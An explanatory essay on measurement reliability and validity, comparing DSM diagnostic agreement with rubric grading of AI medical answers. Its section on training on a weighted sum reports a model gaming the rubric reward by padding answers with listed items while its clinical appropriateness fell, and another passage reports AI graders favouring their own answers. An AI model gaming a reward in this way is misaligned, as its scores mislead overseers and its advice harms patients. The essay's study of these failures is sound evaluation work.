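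*Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) compared the two designs using the same structured interview for DSM-IV. For 49 psychiatric patients, a second rater listened to a recording of the interview, while 218 patients had a second interview with a different interviewer. The average kappa was 0.80 with recordings and 0.47 with separate interviews. Patients' answers to questionnaires about their symptoms were highly stable, and those whose answers changed were no more likely to receive a different diagnosis, so real changes in their condition probably explain little of the gap.

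### The DSM-5 field trials

The American Psychiatric Association chose a test-retest design for its DSM-5 trials at 11 academic centers. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who did not know about any earlier diagnosis. Each clinician conducted their usual interview and then completed a computer checklist of the criteria. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the kappas, including these for adults.

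| Diagnosis | Kappa, all centers | Kappa at individual centers |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (includes dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one center only |

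The figure for depression was alarming because the diagnosis is so common. The criteria had not changed from DSM-IV, so new wording could not have been the cause. The DSM-IV trials had used selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured interviews, and in many of the reliability studies two clinicians rated the same videotape. The DSM-5 trials used unselected patients, many of whom had several disorders at once.

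Suppose a patient has symptoms of PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol misuse. One clinician gives all four diagnoses, while the other thinks PTSD accounts for everything. They agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three, even if they noticed the same symptoms. DSM-III prevented some of these disagreements by giving certain diagnoses precedence over others. Some of the agreement under DSM-III therefore depended on rules that discarded useful clinical information, and later editions dropped many of those rules for that reason.

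*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the journal that published the results, called the reliability of major depression "obviously a problem". It blamed criteria that cover both gravely disabled patients and people who never seek treatment. When adult patients in the trials rated their own depression twice, the intraclass correlations exceeded 0.6. A rating scale and a yes-or-no diagnosis are not strictly comparable, but this result also suggests that the patients' depression was more stable than their diagnoses.

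Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2012), in *DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?*, give a formula that makes these kappas easier to interpret. If a share P of patients receive the diagnosis, the chance that a second clinician also gives it is

κ + P(1 − κ) for a patient who received it the first time

P(1 − κ) for a patient who did not

With a kappa of 0.28 and 30% of patients diagnosed with depression, a second clinician has a 50% chance of diagnosing depression if the first clinician did, and a 22% chance if the first did not. For PTSD, with a kappa of 0.67 and 44% of patients diagnosed, the chances are 82% and 15%.

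### How much agreement is enough

Kraemer and colleagues, who helped run the trials, published their standards a year before the results appeared. They considered a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable. Anything above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous". They argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine, and cited three examples in which clinicians examined the same patients twice. Kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anemia from the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

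Spitzer, Endicott and their colleague Janet Williams objected in a letter to the same journal. They wrote that psychiatric researchers had traditionally considered a kappa below 0.4 poor. They found it odd to treat the skin infection figures as medicine's standard, since the researchers who reported those figures had called them poor. They also pointed out that the DSM-III trials had reached an overall kappa of 0.66 among patients who had two separate interviews, and concluded that ordinary clinicians could achieve at least 0.6.

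In reply, Kraemer and colleagues questioned the DSM-III figure. Clinicians in those trials had chosen which patients to evaluate, and the researchers had trusted them to work independently and to report every result. Clinicians who avoid puzzling patients will agree more often. Kraemer and colleagues had already warned that researchers can exaggerate reliability by studying only obvious cases and obviously healthy people, leaving out the "ambiguous middle".

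Spitzer's side had the stronger argument about medicine, because three examples with such low figures hardly establish a standard, but Kraemer's side was right that the DSM-III figure came from an easier test. Labels such as "good" don't settle the dispute. Boberg and colleagues point out that Spitzer and Fleiss accepted only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory in the 1970s, whereas the DSM-5 trials called 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Asking what someone will do with the verdict is more useful. A diagnosis that a second interview has an even chance of confirming is a weak basis for starting treatment, but it may be a reasonable basis for arranging that interview.

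### Graders who read the same answer

Graders of AI answers, including the HealthBench physicians, almost always read the same finished text, so their agreement is joint-rating agreement. It cannot show how much a model's score would change if someone repeated the whole test.

Suppose two graders apply the fever rubric to an answer that meets items A, B and C, and both score it 14/18, or 0.78. The same model then answers the parent's question again but leaves out the warning about urgent care. This answer meets only B and C, and both graders score it 9/18, or 0.50. The graders agreed on every item both times, but the model's score fell by more than a third.

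The wording of the question can have a similar effect, because a parent who writes "my newborn feels hot" may get different advice from one who writes "my baby has a fever". The choice of rubric author can too, as with the security reports that passed under one rubric and failed under another.

A full test-retest study of rubric grading would repeat each of these steps. Researchers would have the model answer each question several times, sometimes with the question reworded. Different authors would write rubrics for each question, and different graders would apply them. The researchers could then estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the prompt, the author and the grader.

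Not every user needs such a study. A hospital reviewing one answer that a patient has already received needs to know whether other graders would judge that text the same way, which joint rating can show. A developer comparing two models does need the study, to learn whether the same model would win again with new answers and another author's rubric.

### The effect of lopsided verdicts

Agreement figures also depend on how often graders mark items as met. Two graders who agree on 90% of verdicts and each mark half the items as met have a kappa of 0.80. Now suppose that they still agree on 90% of verdicts, but each marks 90% of the items as met. By chance, both would mark "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and "not met" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Expected agreement is therefore 0.82, and

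κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The graders disagree on the same number of items in both cases. Several papers had already criticized kappa for this sensitivity when Uebersax published *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* in 1987. But the lower kappa also reflects a real weakness. In that case, the graders agree that 85 of 100 items are met and 5 are not, and they split on the other 10. Of the 15 items that at least one grader fails, they agree on only 5.

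Researchers have devised alternatives that fall less, or not at all, when verdicts are lopsided. One is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which always sets chance agreement at one half and so equals 2p_o − 1. Another is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

p_e = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average share of items that the two graders mark as met. This estimate is highest, at 0.50, when half the items are met, and it shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided. With 90% of items met it is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

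The table compares these measures for pairs of graders who agree on 90 of 100 verdicts. Macro F1 is calculated by treating one grader's verdicts as correct. In the last row, that is the grader who marks 90 items as met.

| Verdicts | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders mark 50 items as met | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Both mark 90 as met | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
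| One marks 90 as met, the other all 100 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

The grader who marks all 100 items as met has the highest AC1 in the table but a low macro F1, and could have given the same marks without reading any answers. AC1 avoids penalizing graders merely because most answers were good or most were bad, while macro F1, which OpenAI reported for HealthBench, helps show whether a grader finds the uncommon failures. A reader who has only one of these figures also needs to know how many items were met.

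### MedQADE and MedRealMM

The effect appears in real data on MedQADE, a German medical test. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had ten physicians judge five models' answers to 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. The physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Two of the models were a small and a larger version of Google's Gemma.

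| Agreement between pairs of physicians | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89.1% | 82.9% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| PABAK | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Physicians agreed more often about the smaller model's answers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was no higher. Only 13.6% of the answers were correct, and two people who each marked that share correct at random would agree about three-quarters of the time. The small difference between the two models' kappas could be due to chance. Philipp and colleagues report several measures because no single one describes agreement well for both models.

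An agreement figure also depends on whom a grader is compared with. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average was 0.71, because a majority is less erratic than one physician. The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority. That is slightly below 0.71, which is the fairer comparison because it also measures agreement with a majority. Compared with 0.61, the grader would seem to outperform physicians.

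These figures exclude verdicts on which a physician abstained, so they leave out some of the borderline answers. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. A model can also have a high kappa and still favor its own answers. Four of the five models that graded their own answers were 8 to 16 percentage points more generous to them than models from other families were.

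*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 to check the grading of a test built from real online consultations in China. Three AI graders and a panel of physicians applied 1,797 rubric items to the same answers from Claude Opus 4.7. AC1 was 0.87 to 0.89 between the AI graders and 0.81 to 0.83 between each AI grader and the physicians. These figures seem reassuring.

The physicians gave the answers an average score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 49.3 to 52.7 from the AI graders. That gap of 7 to 10 points is nearly as large as the difference on this test between physicians who had ample time and reference materials and physicians doing routine online work, which was about 10 points.

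Most of the gap came from items that reward good behavior, which the physicians were more willing to mark as met. AC1 between GPT-5 and the physicians was 0.77 on these items and 0.92 on items that describe faults. The higher figure may be partly due to how rarely the answers contained the listed faults. A grader that never marked a fault would still have a high AC1 on those items, while missing the unsafe advice that an overseer would most want to catch.

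### Verdicts predicted without the answer

Graders could also agree because they react to the item in the same way and pay little attention to the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tests how well the text of an item predicts the verdict. Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, graded four small models' answers to HealthBench questions. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the wording of the items, without the answers or the conversations.

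On items held back from training, the classifier correctly predicted 83% to 90% of the verdicts, depending on which model had written the answers. But most verdicts were the same, and for two of the four models, always guessing the more common verdict seems to have been more accurate than the classifier. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the share of "met" verdicts and the share of "not met" verdicts that the classifier predicts correctly. Always guessing the same verdict scores 0.50 on this measure, and the classifier scored 0.80 to 0.88.

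The pattern held in more than one set of questions. A classifier trained on standard HealthBench items beat chance on HealthBench Hard items, and vice versa. Wording also predicted verdicts better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a test of AI research reports. Items that Qwen marked as not met tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail".

These results do not prove that Qwen ignored the answers. Some items are harder to meet than others, and their wording can reveal this. If small models seldom ask a baby's age, a classifier can learn that answers usually fail items about asking for missing information. A careful grader would usually mark those items as failed too.

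The study measured only one grader, so it cannot show how much of the agreement between two graders comes from the wording. A rough calculation gives an idea of what is possible. Suppose that "met" and "not met" are equally common, and that each grader's verdict matches the classifier's prediction with probability a. If the graders have nothing else in common, their kappa will be

κ = (2a − 1)²

When *a* is between 0.80 and 0.88, this is 0.36 to 0.58. If two such graders had an observed kappa of 0.80, the wording could account for about 45% to 72% of it. Some of that share would be legitimate agreement about which items are hard. The range may also not apply to stronger graders or to items that recur across many conversations, such as those in HealthBench Consensus. Those items explained little of the variation in physicians' verdicts.

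A second experiment gives more direct evidence that Qwen read poorly. For each of 493 items, another small model wrote one answer intended to meet the item and one intended to violate it. Qwen gave the right verdict on both answers in 37.7% of the pairs, the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%, and the same verdict on both in 44.4%. A grader tossing a coin would be right on both in 25% of the pairs. Some answers may not have met or violated the item as intended, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, the result is weak for a grader whose verdicts were so easy to predict from the items.

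To check whether two graders are reading the answers, researchers can have both apply one item to many answers and calculate kappa for that item alone. The item's wording is then constant, so it cannot explain why the graders pass some answers and fail others. Graders who were responding only to the wording would have a kappa near zero, however well they agreed across the whole rubric. Researchers could also include answers to unrelated questions. For example, if the item is about taking a baby's temperature, a grader who passes a recipe for lentil soup has not read it.

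## How item verdicts are combined into a score

Two graders can agree on every item of a rubric and still disagree about the answer if they use different aggregation rules. For example, one may add up the points while the other fails any answer that misses an item. Psychiatrists and AI developers mostly use variants of three such rules. In the table, s_i is 1 if the answer meets item i and 0 otherwise, w_i is the item's weight, and m is the number of items.

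| Rule | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count threshold | Pass if s_1 + s_2 + … + s_m ≥ k | Five of nine symptoms for major depression |
| Weighted sum | Score = sum of all w_i s_i ÷ sum of the positive w_i | HealthBench |
| All must hold | Pass if s_1 × s_2 × … × s_m = 1 | The security reports that Asgari and colleagues graded |

Suppose an answer to the parent of the feverish baby recommends urgent care, asks the baby's age and explains how to take a temperature, but leaves out fluids. It passes if the rule requires three of the four desirable items, scores 0.78 on the weighted sum, and fails if the rule requires every item.

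### Five of nine symptoms

A count threshold ignores which symptoms a patient has. If two patients each have at least k of m symptoms, the number they must share is only

2k − m

Major depression requires five of nine symptoms, so two patients who qualify may share only one (2 × 5 − 9 = 1). One patient might have low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and tiredness. The other might have loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration, thoughts of death and excessive sleep. Their only shared symptom is disturbed sleep, because the criteria count insomnia and excessive sleep as the same symptom.

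Nine symptoms can form 256 sets of five or more (126 of five, 84 of six, 36 of seven, 9 of eight and 1 of nine). But DSM-5 also requires low mood or loss of interest, which rules out the 29 sets drawn only from the other seven symptoms (21 of five, 7 of six and 1 of seven). That leaves 256 − 29 = 227 ways to qualify.

Most of these combinations occur in real patients. *How many different ways do patients meet the diagnostic criteria* (Zimmerman, Ellison and colleagues, 2015) found 170 of the 227 among 1,566 outpatients, according to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021). *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) found 1,030 symptom profiles among 3,703 outpatients. That total is not comparable with the 227 because the study's more detailed data allowed for 4,096 profiles. The most common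 profile covered only 1.8% of patients. Nearly half of the profiles, 501, belonged to one patient each, and those patients made up 14% of the sample.

Fried and Nesse concluded that depression may not be one consistent syndrome. But counting profiles exaggerates the variety, because a profile found in one person counts as much as one found in hundreds. It also treats two patients who differ by one symptom as being as different as two who differ by eight. Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, examined how often each combination occurred among 155,474 people with symptoms of four disorders. A few combinations were common and most were very rare, because symptoms tend to occur together. In the depression data, the ten most common of 222 combinations accounted for 55.4% of people, according to National Elf Service's *The many faces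 of mental disorders*. Park, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How many different symptom combinations fulfil the diagnostic criteria*, found 119 combinations among 853 Korean patients, and the most common was all nine symptoms.

The rule allows two patients to have almost no symptoms in common, but most pairs share more than that because symptoms are correlated. Adding criteria does not necessarily make a group more uniform. DSM's "melancholic" label is meant to pick out a more uniform group of depressed patients by requiring further symptoms from another list. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found that melancholic patients varied about as much as non-melancholic ones, with 0.61 distinct profiles per patient compared with 0.62, because the extra list gave them more ways to differ.

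Rubric scores can hide the same variety. Without aspirin, an answer to the parent can score 9 out of 18 by meeting A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. An answer that meets A and C shares no items with one that meets B and D, and only the first tells the parent to get urgent care. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* makes a similar criticism of clinical trials that enroll patients by their total on a depression scale, because the symptoms behind equal totals are not interchangeable.

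### Compensation in a weighted sum

Weights make some items count more than others, but they do not make any item necessary. An answer that meets only A, the warning about urgent care, earns 5 of 18 points, or 0.28. An answer that asks the age, explains the thermometer and recommends fluids, but never mentions urgent care, earns 13, or 0.72. If the baby is six weeks old, the parent would be much better off with the first answer.

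This property, called compensation, lets an answer make up on some items what it loses on others. A large enough weight on one item can prevent compensation for that item. Leaving aspirin aside, A would have to be worth more than B, C and D together, so at least 14 points. The answer with only A would then score 14/27, or 0.52, and the answer with everything else 13/27, or 0.48. But only one item in a rubric can outweigh all the others combined. If the author also considers aspirin disqualifying, the weights cannot fully enforce both requirements. Under the original weights, an answer that meets all four desirable items and recommends aspirin still scores 0.67.

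Compensation is harmless, and even useful, when the items can substitute for one another. It also limits the effect of grading errors. If a grader overlooks the sentence about fluids, the score drops by 0.22, whereas under a rule that all items must hold, the same mistake turns a pass into a fail.

### Requiring every item

Those slips add up quickly. If a grader wrongly fails a good answer on any one item with probability e, and the errors are independent, the answer passes all n items with probability

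(1 − e)^n

Suppose an answer must meet all ten items to pass, and a grader has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good answer on each item. If these errors are independent, a good answer passes with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the grader would reject about four good answers in ten. With 30 items, it would reject almost four in five. To pass 95% of good answers on ten items, the grader could make an error on only about one verdict in 200.

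This calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the grader's errors are independent. If the errors all fell on the same unusual answers, 95% of good answers would pass however long the list was. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, because a confusingly written answer is likely to cause errors on several items.

One remedy is to tolerate one or two failed items. Asgari and colleagues found that most of the correct reports that a strict rubric had rejected passed when they allowed one failed item. The table shows the downside of this tolerance for ten items and a grader who makes independent errors on 5% of verdicts in either direction.

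| Rule | Good answers that pass | Answers missing one essential item that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items | 60% | 3% |
| At least nine | 91% | 65% |
| At least eight | 99% | 93% |
| The essential item and at least eight of the other nine | 88% | 5% |

Allowing one failure passes about two-thirds of the answers that omit the essential item, because a missing warning counts the same as a missing remark about fluids. The rule in the last row, which has the same form as the DSM-5 rule for depression, does much better, but it only works if the rubric author knows in advance which item is essential.

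### Training on a weighted sum

Compensation matters more when a developer trains a model on the score, because training favors whatever raises the score most easily. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers trained it for 300 steps on medical questions whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 items. An AI grader marked the items, and the weighted sum of its marks was the reward.

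They then measured "coverage" and "appropriateness" on HealthBench questions. Coverage was the ordinary HealthBench score on the items written for each question, which resemble the training items. Appropriateness was the score on the physicians' items from HealthBench Consensus, which were not used in training. Those items concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

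Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the training had worked.

The model's answers were about four times as long after training as before. It answered the test question "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two items for the case. One item required the answer to convey enough urgency, without a referral so wordy or indirect that it might distract the parent from seeking care. The other required the answer to ask for the missing facts or give advice for each likely situation.

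The researchers also had two AI graders compare pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, without a rubric and without knowing which was which. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

A model might learn this because, in a weighted sum, an item adds the same amount to the score whether it is hard or easy to satisfy. A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning needed to get the urgency right, but it can easily add a reminder to drink fluids. Before training the model, the researchers tested this explanation by editing 300 of its answers and recalculating the reward on a scale of 0 to 100.

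| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name something on the list without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |

The paraphrase shows that a change of about one point is probably noise. Deleting the most important advice therefore barely lowered the score, and an answer that lost its main recommendation but gained one medical term scored higher.

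### Grouped items and failure clauses

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, keeps the content of the items but sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if all its items hold, and its weight is the sum of its items' absolute weights. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. A model sorts the items once, before training.

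For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 items into four groups: recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The first group's failure clause applied if the answer presented the situation as non-urgent.

Grouping changes how much the model gains from improving on each item. Suppose items A and B are worth 5 points each, or 10 as a group if both are met. The model meets A 20% of the time and B 90% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, raising either probability by ten percentage points adds 0.5 points to the expected total. In the group, the same improvement adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 points for A but only 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for B, so the model gains more from improving on the item it usually misses.

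The rest of the fever rubric could form a second group on home care. This group would require C, D and no aspirin, and would be worth 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 points. Its failure clause might apply when an answer treats the fever as safe to manage at home without saying when to see a doctor.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Groups only | Groups and failure clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets A only | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
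| Meets B, C and D | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Meets A, B and C | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Meets A to D but recommends aspirin | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Grouping alone leaves the second answer well ahead of the first, because the group scores are still added together. The failure clause removes that advantage. The first answer scores 0 in both versions because it did not ask the baby's age, which seems harsh when it contains the most important advice. A rubric author who finds this too harsh could put A in its own group. The author therefore also sets the standard by choosing the groups.

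### Length, wording and the choice of grader

Training with ProRubric raised coverage to 35.0. It raised appropriateness to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum. The researchers also varied the reward in other ways to find out what had made the difference. Each trained result in the table is an average of three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
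|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, with critical items tripled and minor ones cut | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Original items in groups that must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Whole list, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
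| Weighted sum, with one added item on relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

Length does not explain the difference between the rules. The model with the lower length limit wrote much shorter answers than the ProRubric model, yet scored almost ten points lower on appropriateness. Its answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length could explain some of the fall from 54.1.

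Grouping the original items word for word recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, about a third of the loss, so new wording was not the main cause of the gain either. Tripling the weights of critical items had no effect. This fits the arithmetic of compensation, because the other items in a list of 30 can still easily outweigh one item with triple weight. A version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3, so groups did not have to be strictly all or nothing. Under all of the more successful rules, no item earned points entirely by itself.

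The last row of the table suggests that the rubric's content matters as well as the aggregation rule. The added item required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It recovered 8.2 points with the weighted sum unchanged, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers did not count the item as part of their method because it closely resembles what the physicians' items measure, but a rubric author who wanted relevant answers could reasonably have included it from the start. Combining it with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1.

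Even that is well below 54.1. ProRubric still adds its groups together, so extra material can still earn points, and the answers remained three times as long as the untrained model's. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring sample answers without using the rubric as a reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. However, the fine-tuned model did worse than ProRubric on a medical exam.

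The results also varied by subject. On a separate set of general items about relevance and focus, the weighted sum lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them by 16 points in writing. In science, grouping the items in their original wording helped little, and most of the gain came from ProRubric's rewritten groups.

All the scores came from AI graders, and no physician read the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a macro F1 of 0.62 against physicians' verdicts on HealthBench, slightly below the average physician's 0.65. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, although a test with groups from a different model gave a similar result. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the trained models in nearly the same order but was much stricter, scoring the untrained model at 33.7 and the weighted-sum model at 14.4. The drop was smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8, with a grader from the same family as the one used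 in training.

The fall under the weighted sum therefore appears with every grader, but its size depends heavily on the grader. It is less clear whether ProRubric produced better answers than no training. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers about two-thirds of the time, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answers 80% of the time.

### Matching a patient to a prototype

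The reward based on one overall score did as well as ProRubric without any groups. Some psychiatrists have proposed a similar alternative to counting symptoms, called prototype matching. A clinician reads a description of a typical patient with a disorder and rates how closely the real patient matches it overall. The five-point scale in *An Empirically Derived Taxonomy for Personality Diagnosis* (2012) runs from no match to a very good match. A 4 or 5 counts as a diagnosis, and a 3 means the patient has significant features of the disorder.

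When symptoms are counted, a patient with four of five required symptoms is not diagnosed with the disorder, however severe those four are. With a prototype, the clinician can give more weight to a severe or central symptom and record a near miss as a 3. Prototypes also fit the finding by Spiller and colleagues that a few combinations of symptoms are much more common than the rest. Patients with rare combinations may be harder to match to a prototype.

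Most of the evidence concerns personality disorders. *A Prototype Approach to Personality Disorder Diagnosis* reports a test in which a random national sample of 291 psychiatrists and psychologists each described one randomly selected patient. According to the paper, almost nobody had tested an alternative to counting since DSM-III. In *Prototype Personality Diagnosis in Clinical Practice*, Westen, DeFife and colleagues write that several studies suggest prototype diagnoses are about as valid as those from DSM-IV's more complicated rules, and that clinicians prefer them. These findings are a good argument that prototypes are convenient, but they don't show that prototypes identify disorders more accurately. In the study of 291 clinicians, the same person supplied both the information for the DSM diagnosis and the prototype rating, so the comparison could not show whether two clinicians would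 agree.

Critics doubt that clinicians using prototypes will agree. *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* acknowledges that some regard prototypes as a return to the loose descriptions psychiatry used before DSM-III. Two clinicians can read the same description of depression and weigh it differently, with one treating loss of pleasure as central and the other guilt. Each then has a private rule for the diagnosis, which is criterion variance again. Defenders reply that well-built prototypes are reliable. A shared description and scale leave less room for private rules than DSM-II did, but each clinician still decides how to weigh the symptoms.

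Clinicians may already work this way. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair*, a meta-analysis, gives private prototypes as one possible reason the two kinds of interview often lead to different diagnoses. It adds that prototype-based diagnoses usually match the official criteria, so differences in the information gathered may explain the disagreement better. In *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians’ opinion*, clinicians kept their diagnoses after applying the criteria. Either their impressions already fitted the criteria, or they marked the criteria to fit their impressions. In the second case, the counting rule would make the diagnosis look calculated but add little else.

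An AI grader that gives one overall score for a whole rubric decides how much each item matters, as a clinician does when using a prototype. The grader has more guidance than the clinician because the rubric still lists every item. But the rubric's weights no longer determine the score, and the grader's own weights can be quite different. Asgari and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind. When they turned ten separate items into one paragraph, the same grader passed many more faithful answers.

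A developer who uses a single AI model as the grader will not notice this criterion variance, because no second grader can disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used one model to calculate all rewards, so nobody knows whether another model would have weighed the whole lists the same way. For the answer that covers everything except urgent care, one grader might give 3 out of 10 and another 7. The rubric author could narrow that gap by stating that an answer without the warning must score below 3, so that graders again share a rule for the most important item.

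## Whether agreed rubric scores track the quality of written answers

The usual argument for trusting a rubric score is that graders agree on whether an answer meets each item, and the items describe what good answers do, so the score must measure the answer's quality. This argument holds only if the graders' shared verdicts match the overseer's and the aggregation rule combines them sensibly, two assumptions that people seldom state. Each part of the argument could fail separately for the answer to the parent of the feverish baby.

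| What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Graders agree about each item | One accepts "fairly soon" as advice to get urgent care and the other does not |
| Their verdicts match the overseer's | Both accept "fairly soon", but the children's doctor would not |
| The items describe good answers | No item rewards naming danger signs, such as a baby who is limp or hard to wake |
| The aggregation rule is sensible | Advice about thermometers and fluids makes up for a missing warning |

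Agreement figures measure only whether graders agree. A poor rule for combining verdicts can make a score misleading even when every verdict is right, and training on a weighted sum made one model's answers less appropriate while its score rose. Most research on written answers examines whether the verdicts graders share are right and whether the rubric items describe good answers.

### Reliability as a limit on validity

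If two graders give unrelated scores to the same answers, their scores can reveal little about quality. Psychologists have a formula for this limit, which assumes that errors in the two measures are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here R₁ is the reliability of the rubric scores and R₂ is the reliability of the overseer's own judgments. If these are 0.81 and 0.64, the square root of their product is 0.72. Even scores from a rubric that captured exactly what a children's doctor values would then correlate at only 0.72 with the doctor's ratings. More consistent graders would raise that limit, which is a good reason to reduce disagreement.

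Higher reliability raises the limit on how closely scores can track quality, but it doesn't make them track it. A program that scores answers by counting their characters is perfectly reliable, and its scores may have nothing to do with quality. Shared mistakes also count toward reliability. Two graders who always misread "fairly soon" in the same way have higher measured reliability than two who are each right most of the time.

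Multiple-choice medical exams show that a test can be marked very reliably and still have low validity. A machine marks them, so graders cannot disagree. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) used real clinical data to check several popular medical benchmarks. According to the summary in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse.

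Jiang and colleagues also describe IDEA, a tool that medical educators use to grade the reasoning in doctors' notes. With the original version, graders' intraclass correlations were 0.53 to 0.64 on the main scores. A revised version reached 0.84, which raises the highest possible correlation with true reasoning ability to 0.92, up from 0.73 to 0.80. But the revised tool still measures how well doctors write down their reasoning, and a doctor who reasons well may write a poor note.

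### How psychiatrists check a diagnosis from outside

In 1970 Robins and Guze asked for five kinds of evidence to show that a diagnosis is valid, and agreement between clinicians was not among them. They used these validators to argue that schizophrenia with a good prognosis was a different illness from ordinary schizophrenia, and DSM-III later separated the two. In 1980 Kendler sorted an expanded list into validators that come before the illness, such as family history, those present alongside it, and those that come afterwards, such as relapse or response to treatment.

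Spitzer proposed another check, the LEAD standard ("longitudinal, expert, all data"), in *Psychiatric Diagnosis: Are Clinicians Still Necessary?* (1983). Experienced clinicians follow a patient over time, use every available source, including relatives, ward staff and the effects of treatment, and then agree on a diagnosis. Researchers can compare the diagnosis from a single interview with theirs. The expert team in Kvig and Nilssen's Norwegian study worked similarly, and its diagnoses differed greatly from those of the structured interview.

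A LEAD diagnosis is still a judgment by clinicians. If the experts share a mistaken idea of schizophrenia, the standard will contain the same mistake. If they use the official criteria, the standard is not fully independent of those criteria. The advantage of LEAD is that the experts can correct an early impression when new facts contradict it.

Each of these checks has a possible counterpart for the fever rubric.

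| Check in psychiatry | Counterpart for the fever rubric |
|---|---|
| Clinical description | Children's doctors describe in their own words what separates good replies from bad ones, and the rubric author compares this with the items |
| Laboratory studies | Someone checks the temperatures and doses in the reply against a medical guideline |
| Boundary with other disorders | The rubric gives low scores to confident, well-written replies that contain a planted medical error |
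| Follow-up | Parents who read high-scoring replies more often get their babies to a doctor in time |
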